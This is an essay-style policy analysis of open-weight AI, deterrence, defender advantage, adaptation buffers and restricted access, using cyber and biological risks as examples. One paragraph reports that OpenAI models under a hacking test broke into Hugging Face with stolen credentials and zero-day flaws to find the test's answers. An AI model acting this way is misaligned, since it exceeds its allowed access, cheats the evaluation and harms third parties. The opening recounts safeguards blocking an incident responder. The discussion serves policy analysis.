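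Hugging Face first tried advanced models hosted by other firms. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, from leaving the company.

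Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models and datasets or with the software it supplies to others.

The case supports the July statement by open-weight companies that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. A safeguard that refuses everyone can hurt defenders more than attackers, who may have found a way around it. But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack it had already detected, not to stop the intruder, and a small business might not have the hardware or staff to do the same. A closed provider could also solve the problem by verifying its customers and relaxing the safeguards for known security teams.

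The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own models. OpenAI said that during a test of their hacking ability, the models had gained access to the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broken in to find them using stolen credentials and zero-day vulnerabilities. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so the attack did not begin with a person weighing the risk of punishment. The threat of liability may make laboratories more careful with such tests, but in July the defenders protected Hugging Face by detecting and stopping the intrusion.

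### Can victims threaten their attackers?

The second condition for mutual deterrence is that someone can identify the attacker, which a private victim can seldom do. Hugging Face, one of the world's best-known AI companies, had thousands of log entries to study, but when it published its account it did not know which model the intruder had used. OpenAI had discovered its models' unusual activity internally, and the public learned who was responsible because OpenAI disclosed it, which a criminal gang would not have done.

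The American Security Project, a think tank, says that identifying a cyberattacker is slow and uncertain, and that prosecuting one is harder still. Most attacks on Americans come from abroad, and many prosecutions need the help of unfriendly or poorly equipped governments. Police do catch some attackers. In September 2026, a court gave a two-year prison sentence to an operator of the Ryuk ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. He had extorted $1.2 million. Such prosecutions may deter criminals in countries that cooperate, but they rely on police and courts rather than on the victims' AI.

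Victims of a cyberattack usually have no legal right to strike back, even if they know who attacked them. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act make unauthorized access to a computer a crime, and neither has a general exception for victims who retaliate. Lohn observes that states are the only attackers that can claim to use offensive cyber operations legitimately. A company can legally block an intruder, watch its own network and call the police, but if its AI agent follows the intruder into someone else's computer, the company may also be committing the crime of unauthorized access.

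There is a good reason for this restriction. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so a victim who struck back might disable a school or a hospital that had also been attacked. Amateur retaliation would also make it easy for careful attackers to start a fight between two innocent companies. But the restriction denies a hacked company something like the right of self-defense on which the comparison with armed citizens relies.

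Governments place fewer limits on defensive AI that stays inside its owner's network. In joint guidance, the NSA, an American intelligence agency, and agencies in Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend that organizations adopt AI agents gradually and keep people in charge of them, but the guidance is not legally binding. A defender may run into limits sooner from an AI company's terms of use, as Hugging Face did.

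Whether attackers have anything to lose varies a great deal. Lohn sorts them into six groups, and the decision rule for deterrence gives a different answer for each:

| Attacker | Usual aim | What might hold them back |
|---|---|---|
| States | Advantage over other countries | Diplomatic pressure or retaliation by another state |
| Criminals | Money | Arrest, unless their own country protects them |
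| Terrorists | Disruption or destruction | Little, if they accept getting caught |
| Activists | A political or social cause | Arrest |
| Thrill seekers | Curiosity or entertainment | Arrest |
| Insiders | Revenge, or helping an outsider | An employer who can see what they did |

Lohn adds that terrorists have so far shown relatively little technical skill. AI might matter most for them, since they have had the least skill and care least about punishment.

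Cyber weapons also make poor threats. A homeowner can show a burglar his gun without making it less useful, but someone who reveals a secret flaw in a rival's software to prove he could retaliate allows the rival to fix it. Lohn's review lists propositions about cyber conflict by Jervis and two colleagues, one of which is that the advantage comes from using a capability rather than possessing it. If so, two people with equally good AI for hacking would gain little by showing each other what they have. They might even have a reason to attack early, before a patch makes the flaw useless.

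That leaves blocking attacks, which defenders can often do without knowing who is behind them. Patches, passwords and internal barriers work whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign army or a misbehaving AI. The British government plans to do some of this for the whole country through Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would look for weaknesses and block known threats automatically. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects significant difficulties in building it.

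However, another proposition in Lohn's review is that blocking attacks in cyberspace does not deter attackers. The decision rule suggests why. Suppose a break-in is worth $50,000 to a criminal whom nobody can identify, and each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success. An attempt is then worth $5 on average. If it takes $200 of a skilled person's time, the criminal won't bother. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $1, he will go ahead, and he will probably try everyone else's systems too.

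Defenders could still deter the attacker by making success five times less likely, which would bring the value of an attempt down to the $1 it costs. As attempts get cheaper, they would have to reduce his chances further. If their defenses were good but fell short of this, he would keep trying and mostly fail. Victims could tolerate that, but mutual deterrence is supposed to keep him from trying.

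Some officials doubt that defense alone is enough. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that "We cannot firewall our way out of this problem" and that offense alone was not enough either. Governments can identify some of their attackers and may lawfully respond, so this is a case for them to threaten other governments, but it does not extend to private citizens.

Cyberattacks usually meet the condition of bounded harm better than contagious germs do. Lohn notes that many researchers regard their effects so far as small and reversible. Cyberattacks also played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A company can rebuild its computers from backups, although the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused severe and lengthy disruption.

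The harm one attacker can do is less reliably limited in a cyberattack than in a shooting. Thousands of organizations may run the same program, so an attacker who finds one flaw can hit them all on the same day, and he isn't limited by ammunition. An attack on a power grid or on hospitals could kill people whose own computers were secure. Patching reduces this danger more than any private threat of retaliation could, but it gives the least protection to old industrial systems, where a failure could do the most harm.

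## Stronger defenders, better defenses and restricted access

Where people cannot deter one another, they need another source of safety. Governments could keep defenders stronger than attackers, help build defenses faster than the weapons they protect against, or keep the most dangerous abilities away from most people. These policies can work together, and some supporters of distributed AI already accept parts of all three.

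### Giving defenders more than attackers have

Zuckerberg relies on stronger defenders more than his talk of balance suggests. In his essay for Meta, he writes that people in a free society have tools they can use for harm, but the police and military have more weapons and gather more intelligence. He expects their advantage in AI to come from more computing power and sometimes better models.

Defenders who are stronger than bad actors have superiority, which is very different from parity among citizens. A police force that can overpower any burglar protects a householder whether or not she owns a gun. If defenders must always have this advantage, and nobody knows in advance who the bad actors will be, the defenders have to be stronger than any citizen.

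Zuckerberg also wants a balance of power that favors individuals over governments and companies. The two aims are compatible if the government can defeat any one person or gang but not the whole population acting together. A lightly armed democracy works roughly this way. But this balance doesn't protect against a contagious virus, because one person can do enormous harm by releasing it without being stronger than anyone else.

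To keep defenders ahead, Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with technical staff to help use them. Government engineers could then look for weaknesses in power grids and other critical systems before the public gets the finished model. The companies would also help the police identify people who misuse their services. Zuckerberg opposes long delays to public releases but allows that the government might need "some period of advantage" when new capabilities emerge.

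Some of this conflicts with his other plans. He wants personal AI agents to have a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user is doing, and he wants Meta to publish open-weight models. Meta could not report terrorists who used either one, so the police would have to notice them some other way, perhaps when they ordered materials.

More computing power helps defenders, but they have to spread it out. Suppose a government runs 10,000 AI agents and a criminal runs 100. If the government divides its agents evenly among 1,000 hospitals, power companies and waterworks, each gets ten. The criminal can send all 100 of his against one hospital, outnumbering its defenders ten to one. But if all 1,000 organizations use the same program, the government's 10,000 agents can search it for flaws together, and every organization can install the repairs. Extra computing power therefore helps defenders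 much more when one repair protects many organizations than when each site needs its own work.

### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Defenders can have better models only if they get new abilities before attackers do. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why this usually happens. Training a model to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. Training a program to 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

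Falling costs have an "access effect", where more people can afford to train a model with any given ability, and a "performance effect", where everyone gets a better model for the same money. The companies that spend the most are therefore usually the first to discover a new ability, including a dangerous one, and they have better models by the time others catch up.

The rates they report give an idea of the speed. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed ability to between a third and a quarter of its previous level each year. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and these rates apply to it, the figures are:

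| Years later | Cost of training a model with the same ability | Original cost of the model that $100 million now buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $7.9 million | $1.3 billion |
| 4 | $620,000 | $16 billion |
| 6 | $49,000 | $205 billion |
| 9 | $1,100 | $9.3 trillion |

After nine years a hobbyist could train a model with the dangerous ability, but the leading company would have a far more advanced model by then and might use it to protect people from the hobbyist's. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest, for example, that an advanced model could find a program's flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

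They also explain how the leaders could lose this advantage. A field may have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company gains almost nothing by spending more on the problem, and everyone else catches up. The leaders would then no longer have better models, though they could still run more copies of them.

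A dangerous ability might also first appear in a small, specialized model. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in the same period. A government that watched only the models trained with the most computation could miss a biological tool as small as AlphaFold.

Defenders' lead is least useful when an attack takes far fewer resources than the defense against it. A better model may speed up vaccine design, for example, but design is already quick compared with the other steps. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore think that the spread of some abilities, particularly in biotechnology, could be an unacceptable risk even if defenders stayed well ahead. Governments may also have to pay for defensive uses that companies have no reason to develop. They may have to give AI access to sensitive networks or private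 messages as well, which creates new dangers.

The table assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. If the leading company publishes its weights, the hobbyist can download the model that day, without spending $100 million or waiting nine years. A thief who stole the weights could also skip the wait.

### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It used an index that combines many tests of general ability, on which the average gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

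For computer security alone, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had previously been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Other measurements are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and put the gap in offensive cyber ability at about 5.7 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

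*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. It found that public tests might understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. It also noted that test results could overstate the lag, since the companies that host open models for testers may run them badly.

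AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders with the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. How much they can do in six months depends on what they have to fix. If a patch reaches half of the remaining unpatched users every ten days, fewer than one in 100,000 users will still be exposed after 180 days. But if a water industry replaces half of its remaining old controllers every two years, 84% will still be in use after six months.

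Also, only defenders who can use the closed model get the preparation time. A hospital that has to wait for a comparable open model has no head start over an attacker who downloads it the same day. Zuckerberg's plan to share checkpoints would help government engineers, and through them the operators of critical systems, but would help small businesses less.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner has built a strategy around this delay. Her 2025 *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that called for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. She agrees with them that AI may make terrible attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them, that society is not ready, and that even one success could be catastrophic. But she doesn't think governments can indefinitely keep such models from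 spreading.

Her objection depends on what a policy is trying to control. A government that wants to watch the most advanced AI can concentrate on a few enormous computing centers, because the best models keep needing more computation. Stopping people from getting one particular ability, such as help with making smallpox, is much harder, because AI with that ability gets cheaper every year, until people can run it on a good gaming computer at home.

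Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

Many supporters of open models stop there and conclude that nobody should restrict anything. Toner replies that this doesn't help with the attacks. She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between when people can clearly see a dangerous ability coming and when it becomes widely available. During this period, governments and companies would strengthen society against that ability, with or without AI. They might train power grid operators, stockpile protective equipment or plan how to recover from a large cyberattack.

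The buffer starts when researchers forecast an ability, so it can be longer than the gap between closed and open models. If they see the ability coming six months before any model has it, and open models follow six months after the first closed one, society has a year to prepare. Toner would lengthen the buffer by improving forecasts and temporarily holding back open releases of new abilities. She supports "limited, targeted nonproliferation" for this purpose, so her disagreement with Hendrycks and his colleagues is partly about how long restrictions can last.

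Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. The buffer might be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly made already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. If AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived at once, she would not "particularly like our chances".

Overlapping threats are a serious problem for her plan. Suppose a new dangerous ability comes into view every six months, and each takes two years to prepare for but reaches attackers after one. Society would always be working on defenses against four abilities, and attackers would already have two of them. Defenses that work against many threats, such as clean air or better backups, would ease the problem because people could finish them before knowing what the next threat was.

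The strategy also depends on someone using the time. AISI calls the risk from an open release of a dangerous model persistent and irreversible, so a government that wastes that time cannot recall the model and start again.

### Buterin's case for defensive acceleration

Toner's approach is to respond to each danger as it appears. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed continually steering technology toward defense. This policy, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, is to develop protective technologies faster than the dangerous ones they guard against. The "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic.

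Buterin argued that people can be both free and safe where defense is easy. He pointed to Switzerland, a loosely governed country whose mountains have helped it stay independent. Where attack is easy, people need a powerful protector and may have to accept whatever else that protector does. Better defenses would therefore reduce the need for the central control that Buterin and Zuckerberg fear.

But Buterin doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. He cited Ethereum, whose computers run several independent versions of its software so that a fault in one cannot bring down the network. One version once ran on more than 70% of the network, and it took years of deliberate effort by people who wanted a balance to bring its share below 45%. Buterin concluded that a balance among AIs would be unstable too, because a self-improving AI might pull ahead very quickly, and people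 would be unable to restore the balance once AIs were stronger than them.

Zuckerberg and Buterin both want power widely shared and worry about a self-improving AI. Zuckerberg claims that people with competing interests "naturally" check one another, but Buterin thinks somebody has to maintain the balance on purpose, and that it may fail anyway.

He is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, but in a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he also considered what to do if defenses didn't arrive in time. He favored making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that was not enough, he suggested building industrial AI chips with a switch that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, which could approve all of them or none, so no government could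 shut off only its rivals' chips.

### When better defenses make trouble

One of the two main objections critics raised to defensive acceleration in 2026 comes from the study of war, where a shield can encourage its owner to attack. In a hypothetical case, Countryland's border walls were purely defensive, but they made a germ attack more tempting to Stateground by protecting it from its own germs. Critics conclude that defensive technology is no substitute for diplomacy, and that Countryland might have been safer with no wall and an alliance with Stateground.

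This objection is strongest for rival governments. A country that could protect its own people from every virus would have less to fear from releasing one, so its neighbors would have reason to worry even if its motives were good. It could reassure them by sharing the technology. The objection is weak for a lone terrorist, because cleaner air for his intended victims would not make him more dangerous, and they were not going to attack him first.

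The other objection is that defenders have unequal resources. A large bank has far more than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software, but people who expect good AI to defeat bad AI often talk about defenders as one group. If AI makes both attack and defense more effective, anyone who faces the stronger attacks without getting the stronger defenses is worse off than before.

Suppose one in ten organizations suffers a serious break-in each year. Suppose also that AI makes attackers four times as successful, but a defensive AI stops nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. An organization's yearly risk then falls from 10% to 4% if it has the defense and rises to 40% if it doesn't. If only a tenth of organizations have the defense, the average risk rises to about 36%. About five in six would need it to bring the average back to 10%.

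This supports one of Zuckerberg's best arguments, that giving people cybersecurity capabilities is how society protects the "long tail of systems", meaning the huge number of small systems that no expert will ever look at. The defense has to reach almost everyone, so a policy that reserves good AI for governments and large companies could leave most targets exposed.

A software company can run a model capable of attacking other people's computers and send repairs to millions of customers, so not everyone necessarily needs an open-weight model with that capability. Many small organizations would be safer with automatic updates than with a powerful AI that nobody on the staff had time to use. Open models matter more for users no company serves, and for those who can't send their data to one, as Hugging Face found.

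### Restricting only the dangerous part

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let most AI spread. They would share technology that favors defense, and restrict technology only if it both favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. This rule would not restrict a tool that helped vandals more than shopkeepers but could never kill many people.

Their plan also treats states and terrorists differently. They expect states to deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI, because each could sabotage a rival's project. They don't expect deterrence to work on terrorists, so the plan relies on restriction instead. Toner lists three parts of this: tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models.

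Restricting offensive technologies while sharing defensive ones is sensible when each technology does one thing. Making respirators doesn't require a stockpile of smallpox, so a government can restrict smallpox and give away respirators. A general-purpose model is harder to divide this way, because whether an ability favors offense depends on how people use it and against what. Skill at finding software flaws helps the developer of a new program, but it also helps someone attacking an old power station, and publishing the model's weights makes both uses available.

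Developers can partly separate a model's dangerous capabilities from its useful ones before they publish it. For example, they can leave out training data about dangerous pathogens, which most users will never miss. This approach is much less promising for software, because a model that cannot recognize security flaws will keep introducing them into the code it writes.

A company that runs its own model can also give different people different access. It might let a hospital's security team analyze an attack but refuse the same request from an anonymous customer. But dangerous users are so rare that even an accurate filter can turn away far more honest users than attackers. Suppose a company receives requests from ten million people interested in biology, of whom 100 intend harm, and its filter judges 99% of people correctly. It stops 99 of the 100, but it also turns away about 100,000 honest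 users, or roughly 1,000 for every attacker. Checking users' identities would reduce these mistakes, but it would also make the service less private and less convenient.

Companies also have commercial reasons not to be strict. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, the industry has often stopped short of restricting its valuable products. The center wants a permanent forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which abilities need limits.

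None of this controls a model on someone's own computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run without a connection to a data center, nobody can detect misuse, enforce safeguards or check what the model is for. It concludes that methods borrowed from nuclear inspections are no longer enough. Once a model is public, governments can still control physical supplies such as synthetic DNA. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend this, as does Zuckerberg.

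Selective restriction can work best before a model is published, and for abilities that few honest people need. Dangerous biology meets that second condition much better than computer security does. In both fields, restriction gives people time, and its value depends on what defenses they build in the meantime.

### The danger of a few holders

Any restriction on a technology leaves someone in control of it, and they may abuse it. A government could use powerful AI to spy on its opponents, and a company could use it to manipulate voters. In the worst case, a small group could use it to seize power permanently.

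The formula used earlier for millions of potential attackers also works for a handful of powerful ones. Suppose five governments or companies control the most dangerous AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of abusing it gravely. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 4.9%. For comparison, suppose instead that many ordinary people hold the technology and each has a one in 100 million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. All these inputs are invented for illustration:

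| Who holds the technology | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 million people | 1% |
| Five powerful holders | 4.9% |
| 5 million people | 4.9% |
| 10 million people | 9.5% |
| 100 million people | 63% |

On these figures, concentrating the technology is more dangerous than sharing it with a million people and less dangerous than sharing it with ten million. Concentrating it is still unsafe, because the chance that at least one of the five would abuse it over fifty years is about 92%. The comparison depends on the 1%, which is invented, and nobody knows the right figure.

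The comparison also treats the two kinds of disaster as equally bad, which they may not be. A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people but would eventually end, while a dictatorship with superintelligent police might kill fewer people but last for centuries. People who disagree about distributed AI may differ in which of these they fear more.

Sharing a technology doesn't remove its most powerful holders. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the biggest spenders usually stay ahead as abilities spread, so society could face danger from them and from everyone else at once. In this example, if a million people got the technology and the five original holders were as likely to abuse it as before, the total yearly risk would rise from 4.9% to 5.8%. Sharing would lower the total risk only if it cut each of the five holders' yearly chance of abuse from 1% to less than about 0.8%. With ten million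 people, everyone else would pose a 9.5% risk, so the total would rise even if the five never abused the technology.

Supporters of openness believe that it restrains the powerful, but neither side has offered enough evidence. A citizen with an open model might expose a rigged benefits system or a campaign of fake messages, but would have more trouble stopping an army. Courts, elections and independent oversight could also lower the 1%. Zuckerberg writes that nobody, himself included, should be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent directors will approve its criteria for releasing models. However, he controls the company, and it has yet to be shown that this arrangement can stop him.

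### The case for openness and the case for monopoly

The digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) has campaigned against Meta for years but agreed with Zuckerberg about open models on the day his essay appeared. Its lawyer Matt Lane argued that people need AI "as much to defend ourselves as benefit ourselves". Others can use AI to break into voting systems, or to profile, manipulate and cheat people. The public needs to be able to examine these AI systems to recognize what they are doing.

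Lane suspected Meta would give its models away to win the market and then add parts it controlled, as he thinks Google did with its Android phone software. He said "we will have lost" if everyone who chose to use AI ran one designed by Meta, even if that AI were fully open.

His argument doesn't depend on mutual deterrence. A person who uses an open model to discover that an insurer is cheating her benefits even if every claim about armed citizens is false. But the argument doesn't show that the public needs every ability an AI model could have. A model doesn't need information about how to assemble a virus to help her understand the insurer's decisions, so Fight for the Future could get much of what it wants even if developers withheld the most dangerous knowledge.

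At the other extreme, some people think governments should monopolize the most powerful AI. They argue that deterrence breaks down as more people get a weapon that is cheap, devastating and almost impossible to stop. They also think defense cannot replace deterrence, because an attacker needs only one method that nobody has prepared for, and releasing two diseases at once would cost little more than releasing one. They want the United States and China to take control early, because controls become more intrusive and less effective as AI gets cheaper. Ordinary people could still use AI to discover drugs, but under supervision that kept them from making weapons.

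The argument about cost is too pessimistic for some defenses. Clean air and good respirators work against two diseases almost as well as against one. The argument is more persuasive for threats such as mirror life, which nobody has a good defense against. If many threats turned out to be like that, a monopoly might be safer.

In response to the fear of tyranny, supporters of a monopoly also say they expect advanced AI to make goods so cheap that a ruler could give everyone an excellent life for a tiny share of the world's wealth. Even if most rulers were selfish, a few generous ones would be enough. These few would also have terrible weapons, so the others could not easily stop them from helping people, much as the United States cannot impose its will on nuclear-armed North Korea.

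This brings back mutual deterrence among a very small group. It may work better there than among millions, since the rulers would know one another and have a great deal to lose. But the generous ruler would have to risk a catastrophic war for people who could do nothing for him in return. Jervis saw the same weakness in American promises to defend distant allies.

The plan also has to last, but the generous rulers could die, change their minds or lose their positions, and the public would have no power to replace them. People who live well only because a ruler allows it are comfortable but not free, and they would have no way to object if he stopped.

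A monopoly could also fail to keep the technology secret. If there were a 10% chance each year that someone stole the weights and published them, the chance of a leak within ten years would be 65%. Society would then face the danger it had given up freedom to avoid, and would be badly prepared unless the government had spent those years building defenses.
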